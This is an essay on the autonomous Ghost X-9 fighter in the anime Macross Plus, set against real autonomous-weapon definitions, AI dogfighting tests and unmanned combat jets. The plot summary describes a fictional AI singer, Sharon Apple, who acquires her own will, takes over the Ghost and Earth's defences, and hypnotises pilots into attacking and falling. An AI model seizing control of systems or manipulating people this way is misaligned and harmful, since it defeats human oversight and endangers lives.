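# The Ghost X-9 in Macross Plus and autonomous weapons

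## Macross Plus and its three fighters

*Macross Plus* is a Japanese science-fiction animation about two test pilots whose rival aircraft both lose out to a pilotless fighter, the Ghost X-9. Bandai Visual released it as four video episodes of 35 to 40 minutes each between August 1994 and June 1995. A 115-minute film, the *Movie Edition*, followed later in 1995. Shōji Kawamori, who co-created the Macross franchise and designed most of its aircraft, was chief director. Shinichirō Watanabe directed under him, and Keiko Nobumoto wrote the script. The Ghost X-9 is an early and unusually detailed fictional example of what diplomats now call an autonomous weapon, one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

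The film condenses the episodes and adds about twenty minutes of new or alternative footage, chiefly a different fight between one of the pilots and the Ghost. Nobumoto had first written the story at feature length, and the film is closer to that plan, according to Macross Wiki's fan-written page *Macross Plus Movie Edition*. Japanese audiences first saw the film at a preview on 27 August 1995, and Anime News Network's *Macross Plus Movie Edition* gives 7 October for the nationwide opening.

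Shoji Kawamori had not wanted to make *Macross Plus*, or at least not as a Macross story. He had declared the story finished in 1984. But by 1993 Japan's asset bubble had burst and sponsors wanted familiar names. *Macross, Too*, Zimmerit's history of the production, quotes him as deciding to take the Macross name and make the series he wanted. He made it at the same time as *Macross 7*, a television series aimed mainly at teenagers. He told Osmond (2019), in *Shoji Kawamori*, that *Macross Plus* was for people who had watched the original series of 1982–83 and were now ten years older. He took the two series in opposite directions and made *Macross Plus* the realistic one, so it is fairer to compare its aircraft with real ones than it would be for most giant-robot animation.

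### The story

Macross Plus is set in 2040, thirty years after a war between humans and an alien race, the Zentradi. On the colony planet Eden, the military is running Project Super Nova, a competition to choose its next main fighter. Isamu Dyson, a gifted and insubordinate pilot, flies the YF-19. Guld Bowman, who is half Zentradi, flies the YF-21. Both are "variable fighters", jets that can transform into walking robots. The two men grew up together and fell out seven years earlier over a mutual friend, Myung Fang Lone. Myung arrives on Eden as the producer of Sharon Apple, an AI singer who appears as a hologram. Myung secretly supplies the emotion in Sharon's concerts.

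The rivalry soon puts Isamu in hospital, though the episodes and the film differ on how. In the episodes, the two pilots fight on the ground with their prototypes in robot form, and Guld shoots the YF-19 with live ammunition he had loaded in place of practice rounds. In the film, according to the Macross Wiki, Isamu is flying an older fighter alongside the YF-21 during a test when Guld forces him into the ground.

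The high command then cancels the competition. It has been secretly developing the Ghost on Earth and considers it better than either prototype. Sharon goes to Earth to sing at the anniversary of the war. A scientist on her staff has fitted her with an illegal chip, and she acquires a will of her own. She takes over the Ghost, the defences around Earth and the *Macross*, the giant old warship that gives the franchise its name.

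Isamu steals the YF-19 and sets off for Earth with its engineer, Yang Neumann, to beat the Ghost and prove that fighters still need pilots. Guld goes after him in the YF-21. They get through the orbital defences and fight each other until Guld remembers that he was the one who assaulted Myung, a memory he had suppressed for years. The two reconcile and split up. Guld takes on the Ghost and dies destroying it. According to a user-written scene-by-scene comparison on IMDb, he releases the YF-21's safety limiter and deliberately rams the Ghost only in the film; in the episodes he simply crashes into it. Isamu flies at the *Macross*, where Sharon is holding Myung, and nearly dies when Sharon's singing puts him into a trance. Myung's voice wakes him, and he destroys the computer that houses Sharon.

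### The real aircraft behind the story

The competition between two prototypes at a desert test centre has an obvious model in the US Air Force's Advanced Tactical Fighter programme, set up in the 1980s to find a stealthy successor to its main air-combat fighter. In *Flashback*, an article from the Air Force's history office, Landis traces the concept to studies from 1971. Lockheed's YF-22 and Northrop's YF-23 competed on test results at Edwards Air Force Base in California in 1990, and Lockheed won the following year. Eden's test centre is called New Edwards. Guld's YF-21 borrows heavily from the shape of the losing YF-23, while Isamu's YF-19 looks like the Grumman X-29, an experimental 1980s jet with forward-swept wings.

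Both aircraft in the American contest had a pilot, and the winner went into service as the F-22. Macross Plus added the unmanned Ghost and the cancellation of the contest in its favour.

The test-base setting predates the fly-off. In Bandai Making Journal's *Advanced Valkyrie* (1985), Kawamori discussed a planned series of model aircraft with a background story about experimental fighters at a research base. He never completed the project, but much of its premise returned in *Macross Plus*.

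Kawamori's visit to the real Edwards may be just as old. He described it in an October 1995 book interview, translated into English as Zimmerit's *Skies, Planes, and Macross Plus*. It was part of his first trip abroad, which also included Cape Canaveral, a NASA centre in Huntsville and several air museums. A shot of the project commander's office was based on a photograph from a NASA room at Edwards. Kawamori placed the trip between "the previous TV series" and "the theatrical version". The translator suggested, with question marks, that he meant *Macross 7* and the *Movie Edition*, but the first Macross series and its 1984 film fit much better. Kawamori recalled watching the aerobatic pilot Art Scholl at an air race, apparently on the same tour, and Scholl died in September 1985 while filming for *Top Gun*. If so, Kawamori saw Edwards before he planned Advanced Valkyrie, and he did not make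 the trip as research for *Macross Plus*, although he later used it that way. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Macross Plus* entry records separate research flights that he and the action animator Ichirō Itano made at a civilian dogfighting school in California.

On that tour, Kawamori saw an elderly stunt pilot, evidently Bob Hoover, shut down both engines in mid-air, carry on with his rolls and land in a crosswind. Kawamori said the display gave him a hint for the anime, in which Isamu survives Guld's missiles by cutting his engines and gliding. He also saw the launch of a weather satellite and was startled by how much faster it left the ground than a space shuttle. He explained that the rocket could accelerate at twenty times Earth's gravity because nobody was on board. This is the closest he comes in the interview to the idea behind the Ghost.

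The interviewer also asked whether the fictional world was deliberately linked to the real one. Kawamori answered that it reflected world politics in the years of the Gulf War, after the Cold War, and the development of computers and virtual reality. He was describing a setting, so the remark does not show that he foresaw drone warfare, and the conversation then turned to virtual idols. He also does not discuss the Ghost in his later interviews with Osmond or in Ani-Gamers' *Shoji Kawamori and Hidetaka Tenjin Talk Macross in the US*, recorded in 2023. When asked there about the current state of AI, he talked about animation, education and what people can do that AIs cannot.

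### Hand controls, a brain interface and an AI

Most of what fans know about the three aircraft comes from printed books and data sheets rather than the screen. The Macross Compendium, an online reference work, brings these sources together. Their figures are best treated as background written around the story, and they do not always agree. Macross Compendium's *YF-19* gives the empty weight of Isamu's aircraft as 8,750 kilograms, with 8,730 and 8,759 as alternatives. A note adds that the data were collected on Eden and need adjusting for Earth's air and gravity. The printed history also follows the film without noting that the versions differ. In Macross Compendium's *X-9*, the YF-21 releases its limiter and rams the Ghost, as it does in the film.

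With that caution, the printed data are useful on how each machine is flown.

| Aircraft | Who or what flies it | How the commands reach the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| YF-19 | Isamu Dyson | Hand controls, through a flight computer |
| YF-21, second prototype | Guld Bowman | Brain interface, with a hand control for emergencies |
| Ghost X-9 | An AI derived from Sharon Apple's | Directly, from the AI on board |

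The YF-19 is the most traditional of the three fighters, but it still relies on computers. Isamu moves a side-stick, a small control lever beside the seat, and a digital system adjusts the wing and engine nozzles in response. The Macross Compendium lists "Super AI control avionics" among its equipment. Seven pilots flew the prototypes in turn because of casualties during testing.

The YF-21's computer reads the pilot's brain signals as commands and sends images directly to the brain, so Guld sits in an almost closed cockpit and hardly needs a window. According to Macross Compendium's *YF-21*, only the second prototype, which Guld flies, has this system; the first had an ordinary cockpit and controls.

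The Ghost has no pilot. Its AI uses data from Sharon Apple, and the Macross Compendium calls it completely autonomous, unlike earlier unmanned Ghosts, which had a "semi-autonomous" AI. In the YF-21, Guld still decides where the aircraft goes and what it shoots at, though the brain interface changes how quickly and closely he can command it. The story's high command treats each of the three aircraft as needing less from a human than the last, which is misleading for the YF-21.

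### Remotely piloted, semi-autonomous and autonomous

People often use "drone" for anything without a cockpit, which obscures the distinction that matters most in law, whether a person is flying it. A remotely piloted aircraft still has a pilot, who sits somewhere else. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the American directive on autonomy in weapons, uses the broader term "remotely operated platform" for a craft actively controlled by an operator who is not on board.

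The directive's other categories depend on who chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it.

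If an officer sends an unmanned fighter against a particular formation of four enemy jets, the fighter counts as semi-autonomous even if it does all the flying, tracking and shooting itself, because that formation is a "specific target group". If the officer tells it to attack any jet of a certain model, it counts as autonomous, because a model of aircraft is too general to be such a group. The flying may be identical in both cases. By the same test, the missiles that Guld fires from his crewed aircraft after getting a lock on Isamu are semi-autonomous, assuming they home in on the target he chose.

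States negotiating in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have provisionally agreed on a similar definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their expert group's working draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In a United Nations transcript of a later session, the group's chair said that a system still meets the definition if an officer names only a type of target and the system decides which objects of that type to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, called the version in the group's draft report workable and urged states not to weaken it.

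*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the American definitions need an update.

The Ghost was not designed to be remotely piloted, since the AI that flies it is on board. It is less clear whether its builders meant it to choose its own targets. The word "autonomous" in the printed data describes how the AI controls the aircraft, and a fighter can fly itself while an officer picks its targets. Still, the data contrasts it with the semi-autonomous Ghosts, which suggests that it was meant to choose for itself, so "autonomous weapon" is the best reading of the design. The final battle is clearer, because Sharon has taken control and no human selects the targets. The American directive defines an operator as a person, so Sharon does not count as one, and the Ghost that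 Guld fights over Earth has no operator.

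## What a fighter gains by having no pilot

### The story's case for the Ghost

In the printed background to *Macross Plus*, the Ghost is lighter and can manoeuvre right up to the limits of its design because it needs no equipment to keep a pilot conscious. Macross Compendium lists the equipment the rival YF-19 needs: a seat that helps the pilot endure high g (acceleration in multiples of Earth's gravity), g-suits for the upper and lower body, breathing gear that supplies air under pressure, and a pressurised cockpit. The Ghost's wings are small because its body itself produces lift, and the main wing folds to change how the aircraft handles.

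The Ghost X-9 is also heavily armed. Macross Compendium lists five laser guns and an internal launcher with 29 missiles, each of which can tilt 15 degrees forward or back before firing. Space boosters add four launchers for smaller missiles. The onboard AI controls all of this, and the printed data rate the Ghost above the new piloted fighters in every respect.

The high command had little evidence for believing that. The officers behind the secret project, led by a General Gomez, made the Ghost their unofficial choice for the next main fighter because it did well in simulated combat. They planned to unveil it after the anniversary ceremony. The printed history mentions no trial of the Ghost against either prototype, and Isamu flies to Earth partly to demand one.

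### How much harder an unmanned fighter could turn

The claim about manoeuvring is easy to put into numbers. In a level turn, an aircraft banks so that its lift both holds it up and pulls it round. Suppose the lift is n times the aircraft's weight, which is what pilots mean by "pulling n g". The upward part of the lift has to equal the weight. By Pythagoras, that leaves a sideways pull of √(n² − 1) times the weight. Setting this equal to the force needed to move in a circle at speed v gives the radius of the turn:

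r = v² / (g√(n² − 1))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The rate of turn is v divided by r. The table gives the results for a speed of 250 metres per second, or 900 kilometres an hour.

| Load | Radius of turn | Rate of turn | Time to reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 g | about 710 m | 20° a second | 9 seconds |
| 20 g | about 320 m | 45° a second | 4 seconds |
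| 31 g | about 205 m | 70° a second | 2.6 seconds |

Air forces ask pilots to withstand roughly 9 g at most, and only for seconds at a time. In the Zimmerit interview, Kawamori gives a figure of 20 g for the satellite rocket, although a rocket accelerates in a straight line, while a turning aircraft loads its wings. The YF-19's airframe has a printed limit of 31 g. In the story, then, the human body limits what a fighter can do. Isamu could not survive the turn in the bottom row, although his aircraft could, and the YF-21 has a limiter for the same reason.

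Designers give real fighters only about as much strength as a pilot can use, since any more would add useless weight. Removing the pilot from an existing jet therefore allows very little extra g. Higher g requires a stronger airframe, and the extra structure cancels some of the weight saved by removing the cockpit.

Lift is a harder limit. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of speed, so a wing that can just manage a 9 g turn at 250 metres per second has to fly at about 370 to manage 20 g. The turn radius is about 710 metres in both cases (ignoring what happens to lift near the speed of sound), although the faster aircraft gets round the circle sooner, at 30° a second. A tighter circle requires more lift for the aircraft's weight, so the Ghost's lightness would help. Thrust matters too, because the drag that comes from making lift rises with the square of the lift. At the same speed,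 a 20 g turn produces nearly five times as much of this drag as a 9 g turn. The YF-19 has thermonuclear engines to overcome it, but a real jet would quickly slow down.

Modern air-to-air missiles, which also have no pilots, can already pull several times 9 g, so a fighter that turned at 20 g would narrow their advantage without removing it. It would also have fewer chances to turn that hard. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) traces how fighting beyond visual range, first seen on a large scale in the Vietnam War, gradually became the main form of air combat as weapons and sensors improved. At those distances, finding the enemy first usually matters more than turning tightly.

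### Byrnes and Kreuzer on the machine pilot

The Ghost's other advantage, unrelated to g-forces, is an AI that decides for itself. In *Nightfall*, Byrnes (2014), a US Air Force captain, based his case for a real aircraft mostly on this advantage. He imagined an unmanned fighter, the FQ-X, that no human pilot could beat.

Byrnes started from the OODA loop, the fighter pilot John Boyd's account of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Whoever completes the cycle faster and more accurately tends to win. People take 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to even a simple stimulus. Byrnes argued that a machine could choose a manoeuvre and make millions of corrections to it in that time.

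The FQ-X would use stealth to get close and then attack with a gun. Byrnes expected new materials and the empty cockpit to allow harder turns, but he emphasized aim more. The aircraft would hit a chosen spot on its opponent, such as the first compressor stage of an engine, with an explosive round. Two rounds would cost $20, compared with about $300,000 for a short-range missile. Each aircraft would share what it learned with the others, even from a fight it lost. It could also be stored for years without losing skill, whereas human pilots have to keep flying to maintain theirs.

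Byrnes still wanted a person involved in the killing. He divided an engagement into five phases, searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill, and suggested setting the machine's autonomy separately for each. It could hunt with its radio links off, then call its operator when the moral question outweighed the risk of detection. Or it could fire freely on unmanned aircraft but need consent before killing a person. Either rule would give up some of the speed he was arguing for.

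In *Nightfall and the Cloud*, a reply in the same journal, Air Force major Kreuzer (2015) disputed both the technology and the economics. He noted that experts had been predicting true AI within a generation since the 1940s. He thought the demonstrations Byrnes cited were just programs running calculations for particular scenarios. He argued that an enemy could defeat these programs by fighting in a way the programmers had not foreseen, while a human could draw on other information and on instinct.

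He expected any savings to be "in the range of percentages rather than orders of magnitude". His example was the Global Hawk, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft that cost $40,600 per flight hour in 2010, compared with $31,000 for the piloted U-2. In the same table, the Global Hawk's cost falls to $18,900 by 2013, which weakens his example.

Kreuzer's political argument was better. He argued that sending an unmanned aircraft shows less commitment than sending a pilot, and that allies and enemies both notice. Georgia lost four drones to hostile fire in the run-up to its 2008 war with Russia. United Nations investigators faulted Russia for shooting them down, but also faulted Georgia for aggravating the crisis by flying them. Kreuzer thought Russia would have faced much stronger condemnation if the aircraft had carried pilots. He expected air forces to keep a mixture of piloted, remotely piloted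 and semi-autonomous aircraft.

### AI pilots from the simulator to the F-16

A test of the flying itself came soon after Byrnes wrote. In 2019 and 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a tournament to find out whether AI could learn close-range air combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. Eight teams entered programs that fought one-on-one in a simulator. The organisers supplied practice opponents, ranging from a target that flew straight and level to an AI that had trained by trial and error against earlier copies of itself.

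At the finals in August 2020, Heron Systems, an outsider to defence contracting, won its semi-final 17–2 and beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 for the title. Its AI then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The AI won all five fights, which began from neutral positions at different altitudes, mostly with quick, very accurate gun attacks as the aircraft first met. Banger survived those early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring out of the AI's plane of motion, but still lost. Lockheed's runner-up also beat an instructor-course pilot 5–0, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021).

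DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the AI had an unrealistic advantage because it received perfect information about the state of the fight, which no real sensor provides. But Banger flew in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and felt no g, so the physical strain of flying did not hold him back. The AI won on aim and timing, much as Byrnes had predicted, and it would have been just as dangerous in an aircraft built to carry a pilot.

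DARPA and the Air Force next put AI in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards. According to the U.S. Air Force, the teams made 21 test flights in less than a year and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. The aircraft progressed from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and then to nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) called these the first such tests in the air. The official release did not disclose who won, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *First successful AI dogfight carried out, US Air Force confirms*, so there is no score to compare with the 5–0. By May 2024, the Air Force was confident enough to let its secretary, Frank Kendall, ride along while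 the AI pursued a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

These early flights were still far from combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors, contested surroundings and uncooperative opponents.

The Air Force made progress on the first of these in 2026. The AI used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept another aircraft in tests that Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* dates to April. It completed 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Lockheed had announced in February that its AI had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft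 Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*.

The X-62A is a one-off, but DARPA (2026) announced in July that it was also testing an AI on a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. The programme's manager, James Valpiani, said that many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform, and how far to trust it, in the confusion of real war. The next tests are meant to involve several aircraft fighting beyond visual range.

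### Unmanned jets that fire missiles

The nearest real relatives of the Ghost are collaborative combat aircraft, unmanned jets meant to fight alongside piloted fighters and under their direction. The US Air Force has ordered two types into production, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reported that both have now fired a live air-to-air missile. The Fury fired in July 2026 and the Vengeance in November. The Vengeance's shot was the first by an aircraft of this kind from an internal weapons bay, which helps an aircraft stay hidden from radar. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that the target was digital in both tests, so neither jet has yet shown that it can hit a real aircraft.

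Uncrewed fighters have also begun flying with piloted aircraft and with each other. In October an F-22 pilot gave a Fury broad instructions in flight, and its software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) compares the pilot's role to a quarterback's. In November, collaborative combat aircraft flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics for fighting beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

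A human authorises every shot. According to Anduril's account in TWZ, its software took in the target's track during the July test, and an operator then tasked the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force promises in its announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons". Yet in the same announcement, General Dale White says that they can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if a person picks the target and orders the shot, and the aircraft handles the steps in between. If the parameters were instead an area and a type of enemy aircraft, the aircraft would be choosing its own targets, which would break the promise.

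Rogoway reports that Turkey and Australia have carried out similar test firings with their own unmanned jets, but does not say who authorised the firings.

Japan is at an earlier stage. Its defence procurement agency set out its plans in *航空装備研究所における戦闘支援AIの実現に向けた研究の現在* (2025), a presentation on AI for combat support. The agency wants an AI that makes combat decisions at least as well as a pilot, on board an unmanned aircraft that works with the country's next fighter. The agency would split the job into layers, with one AI setting the team's plan, others deciding how each aircraft moves, and others flying or handling the radar and the shooting. Each must be able to explain its intentions to people, for instance that it was trying to go round from the north.

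The researchers also plan a safeguard, because nobody can fully predict what such an AI will do when designing it. A separate system monitors the aircraft in flight. If the AI is about to endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into the ground, the system hands control to a simpler program of proven reliability. The timing is difficult to set, because a cautious setting keeps interrupting the AI and a relaxed one may step in too late. The safeguard protects the aircraft from crashing but doesn't affect whom it shoots. The presentation assigns the shooting to an AI layer without specifying whether a person must approve it. Flight tests and simulator trials against pilots are still to come.

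### Wingmen or replacements

General Gomez planned to replace piloted fighters altogether, but so far no air force in these programmes has adopted that plan. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) describes the American jets as companions for the piloted F-35 and F-47. After reporting the human's 5–0 defeat, DeMay and colleagues likewise wrote that the goal was to put AI alongside pilots and build their trust in it.

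Byrnes had complained about this in 2014. He thought people talked about unmanned "wingmen" to avoid upsetting anyone, and that the idea assumed, without examination, that such aircraft could not beat piloted fighters directly. The simulator results give him some support, but they came from duels, and winning duels is a small part of what an air force needs a fighter to do. Someone also has to decide which aircraft are hostile and whether to shoot at all, often with poor information.

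Wingmen may not be worth the money either. *From 'Top Gun' to Ghost Bats* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, judges that most mixes of piloted and unmanned jets are less effective than putting the same money and people into extra weapons and decoys for the piloted ones. It makes this claim in a single sentence without figures, and "most" allows that some mixes are worthwhile. Still, the objection is serious, and an AI that shoots better does not answer it.

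The US Air Force wants 500 combat-ready unmanned jets by 2032 and 1,000 eventually. It justifies them by the reach, awareness and survivability they would add, and does not mention tight turns. Their most obvious advantage is that a commander can send one to the most dangerous part of a battle without risking a pilot's life. The high command in *Macross Plus* could have made that argument for the Ghost, but the case made for it in print is almost entirely about performance.

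According to the same printed history, the high command cancelled the Ghost X-9 after Sharon's takeover and reviewed its dependence on AI. In 2041 it announced the piloted YF-19 as the winner of Project Super Nova. It also kept developing unmanned fighters.

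## The YF-21's brain interface and Guld's fight with the Ghost

The YF-21 has a pilot but lacks most of the usual controls. According to Macross Compendium, its brain interface was meant to achieve the "unification of pilot and airframe". Guld flies the YF-21 in the story's only fight between a human and the Ghost.

### From the helmet to the wings and back

Guld's helmet picks up his brain signals, and the YF-21's wings change shape in response. Macross Compendium describes them as composite structures that can change in area and cross-section. A larger, more curved wing gives more lift for a tight turn, and a smaller, flatter one causes less drag in a fast dash. Each engine also has three exhaust flaps that pivot separately to redirect the thrust.

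The interface also sends images directly to Guld's brain from six sensors, one on top of the aircraft, one underneath and four around the nose, so in principle he can look down through the floor. His only direct view outside is through a small round canopy overhead and two side panels. He can also use the radio by thought. The emergency side-stick is under the main display.

The interface removes only part of the pilot's reaction time. It bypasses Guld's eyes and hands, but he still has to recognise what he is seeing and decide what to do. A simple human reaction takes 200 to 300 milliseconds, during which a jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 50 to 75 metres. The Ghost's AI has no such human delay at any stage.

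The interface also doesn't make the YF-21 clearly better than the hand-flown YF-19. According to the user-written comparison on IMDb, the episodes include a montage of the two prototypes' tests, most of which the YF-19 wins. But in the printed data, the YF-21 performs well in simulated combat against the YF-19.

### When the pilot's mind fails

Guld temporarily lost control of the YF-21 in January 2040, during the first test of its weapons system. Later that month the project's director, Colonel Millard Johnson, concluded that Guld might have a neurochemical imbalance because of his mixed human and Zentradi ancestry. Macross Compendium records that Millard suppressed the finding and kept Guld on as pilot. Simulated combat and weapons tests continued with both prototypes.

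The printed background calls the interface extremely delicate and warns that the pilot may lose control when the mental feedback breaks down. It doesn't explain the mechanism, but the weakness is clear. A pilot with a stick can be furious, frightened or distracted and still hold his hand steady, which keeps his feelings from affecting the aircraft. Without the stick, the computer has to work out which brain signals are commands and which are unrelated thoughts. Guld is especially prone to distraction because he is flying against a man he hates and has suppressed a memory for seven years.

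Millard's decision made this worse by hiding a possible cause that had been found in testing, even though test programmes exist to find such faults. The interface wasn't to blame for everything Guld did wrong, though. In the episodes, Guld himself loaded the live ammunition before the fight, and it later put Isamu in hospital.

The YF-21 lost the competition partly because of the interface and partly because it cost too much. Its complicated wing was never meant for mass production. But the military thought highly of the aircraft's performance, and in 2042 gave a special operations unit a small number of VF-22s, a version of the YF-21.

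Real experiments in flying by brain signals have been much more modest. In 2013, five volunteers at the University of Minnesota steered a small quadcopter through foam rings by imagining hand movements while a cap of electrodes recorded their brain activity. In 2014, the Technical University of Munich tested similar caps on seven people in a flight simulator, and one of them followed eight out of ten set headings to within ten degrees. The Munich team noted that its pilots no longer felt the resistance in the controls that normally warns them of heavy loads on the aircraft. DARPA used implants. It disclosed in 2015 that Jan Scheuermann, who is paralysed, had flown a simulated F-35 through electrodes in her brain, and in 2018 that another volunteer had directed three simulated aircraft at once while the implant also sent signals back to the brain. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine*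 in January 2025, a paralysed man flew a virtual quadcopter around an obstacle course by thinking about moving his fingers. All of these experiments used simulators or small drones, and no air force has publicly flown a fighter this way. The F-22 pilot who directed an unmanned Fury in October 2026 left the flying to software, which requires far less from the link between person and machine.

### Guld against the Ghost

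Guld fights the Ghost, which Sharon controls, over Macross City. He can't match it while his safety limiter is on. In both the episodes and the film, he pretends that the Ghost has destroyed him. In the episodes, he flies out of the explosion intact, keeps fighting and then crashes into the Ghost. In the film, he falls for a while, then comes back with the limiter off, and a much longer chase follows.

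Guld also makes the aircraft lighter by shedding its arms and legs. A variable fighter doesn't need its limbs while it flies as a jet, but most designs can't drop their legs because the engines are inside them. The YF-21 can because its engines are in the main body. Tamashii Web's *DX CHOGOKIN YF-21 (GULD GOA BOWMAN USE)*, a toy maker's product page, describes shedding the limbs and releasing the limiter as a single "high maneuver mode", so the shed limbs presumably belong to the film's version of the fight as well. If the limbs made up a fifth of the aircraft's mass (the printed data give no figure), the same thrust and lift would let it accelerate and turn a quarter harder without them.

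According to published figures, the YF-21's two engines together produce up to 82.4 tonnes of thrust in air, and the empty aircraft has a mass of 9.55 tonnes. In a straight line, the engines could therefore accelerate it at about 8.6 g, or less with fuel and a pilot on board. The airframe is rated to 32.5 g. Speed itself does no harm, so if these figures are right, the worst load on Guld must come from hard turns, although an IMDb contributor describes his organs giving way as the aircraft gets faster. At 32.5 g, a man who weighs 80 kilograms on the ground would press into his seat with a force of 2.6 tonnes.

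A real pilot would pass out long before the g-forces killed him. In a tight turn, blood drains from the head towards the legs, and the brain has only about five seconds' worth of oxygen in reserve. This is a particular problem in the YF-21 because the pilot flies it with his brain, which is the first organ to fail. Guld wears the same kind of pressure suit and breathing gear as Isamu. The interface removes the delay of using his hands, but it does nothing to help him stay conscious.

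In the film, Guld still keeps going to the end. According to IMDb, his eyes burst just as he reaches the Ghost. According to Macross Wiki, his head explodes inside the helmet before the collision, which would mean the YF-21 flies the last stretch on a course he has already set. The film then shows him drifting into orbit.

### Isamu's engines and Myung's voice

Isamu had survived his fight with Guld a little earlier by cutting his engines and gliding. Guld had six sensors feeding images into his brain, but he mistakenly believed the missiles had killed Isamu.

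The trick goes back to Bob Hoover's air-show display. In the Zimmerit interview, Kawamori recalls that Hoover dropped with both engines off and then climbed again. An aircraft can do this because its speed is a store of energy. Ignoring drag, the height it can gain without power is

h = v² / 2g

where v is its speed. At 250 metres per second, that comes to nearly 3,200 metres. Drag would reduce this a good deal, but a pilot with that much in hand has time to glide, wait and restart. Whether it would shake off a missile is more doubtful. A heat-seeking missile might lose interest in a cooling exhaust, but engines stay hot for some time after shutdown, and a missile guided by radar would not care.

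Hand controls don't protect Isamu from Sharon, however. She first hypnotises his engineer, Yang, who shoots at Isamu but hits only his helmet. Isamu ejects Yang from the aircraft. Sharon's singing then puts Isamu into a trance, and the YF-19 falls towards the ground because he isn't using the controls, which still work. Myung's voice wakes him. In the film, according to Macross Wiki, Sharon tries to take him back, and he smashes his head against the console to stop her from appearing. He then gets past the *Macross*'s guns and destroys Sharon's computer.

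The YF-19 also fails when its pilot's mind fails, though it takes a greater mental disturbance. The YF-21's interface was more fragile than a control stick because it passed Guld's stray emotions to the wings, but no control system could have saved a pilot who had stopped trying to fly.

### How to read the ending

Isamu stole the YF-19 to prove that human pilots are better, but he never gets his duel with the Ghost because Guld fights it for him. Isamu instead beats a computer inside a warship, and he needs another person's help to do it. So although he survives, Sharon is gone and the YF-19 wins the contract, the ending doesn't show that human pilots are better. His engine-off escape does show a kind of flying that an opponent might not expect, which was Kreuzer's main argument for keeping people in cockpits, but the opponent he fools with it is Guld, a human.

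A darker reading is that a human can match the machine only by dying. The film supports this strongly, since Guld catches the Ghost when he stops protecting himself and uses a crewed fighter as a missile. It is a poor exchange, because a factory can build another Ghost and nobody can replace Guld. The episodes support the reading less well. Guld dies there too, but he doesn't choose to ram the Ghost, and without the limiter scene his death seems to result more from a hard fight than from the strain of keeping up with the machine.

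The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction argues that the story never decisively settles its questions about the Ghost in favour of human agency. It notes that AI-run machines operate alongside human pilots in later Macross stories. It also argues that Guld complicates the contest between human and machine, because his interface and Zentradi inheritance make his flying different in kind from Isamu's, which relies on human reflexes. If Guld is partly the machine's pilot and partly a component of it, his draw with the Ghost is hard to credit to either humans or machines.

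This is the best of the three readings, but "undecided" is too broad. The film nearly settles the question of flying ability. Guld can catch the Ghost when he manoeuvres as freely as it does, but no human can survive doing so. The film leaves open whether winning such a duel is a good enough reason to replace pilots.

### What Kawamori has said about pilots and drones

Kawamori's clearest comment on automated weapons came twenty-one years after the film, in T-ONO's *Shoji Kawamori Interview @ Anime Expo 2016*. He said that he had built their arrival, and the shift in air combat from manned aircraft to drones, into *Macross Plus*, and that the same shift was now happening in the real world. He also said he had created Sharon because artificial intelligence was developing rapidly at the time, not because of the idea of a virtual diva.

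He was explaining *Macross Delta*, a television series from the same year. He had started from the premise that "at the current rate the pilot cannot beat the drone", so he had a group of singers strengthen the pilots, whose senses sharpen as they synchronize with the music. That premise fits the darker reading of *Macross Plus* better than the triumphant one, since a pilot without help loses. But it was for a later story, and he didn't say that it settles who was better in 2040.

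Kawamori had already ended the war in the original series with a song. In 2020 he told 平林, in *河森正治氏インタビュー*, that victory by a powerful weapon or a heroic pilot would only have been force beating force, which he found too obvious. *Macross Plus* complicates this because Sharon's singing is itself a weapon, and Myung's voice undoes it. In *Delta*, music again helps the right side. These stories are of little use for forecasting real air combat, where nothing yet has the effect that song has in the series.

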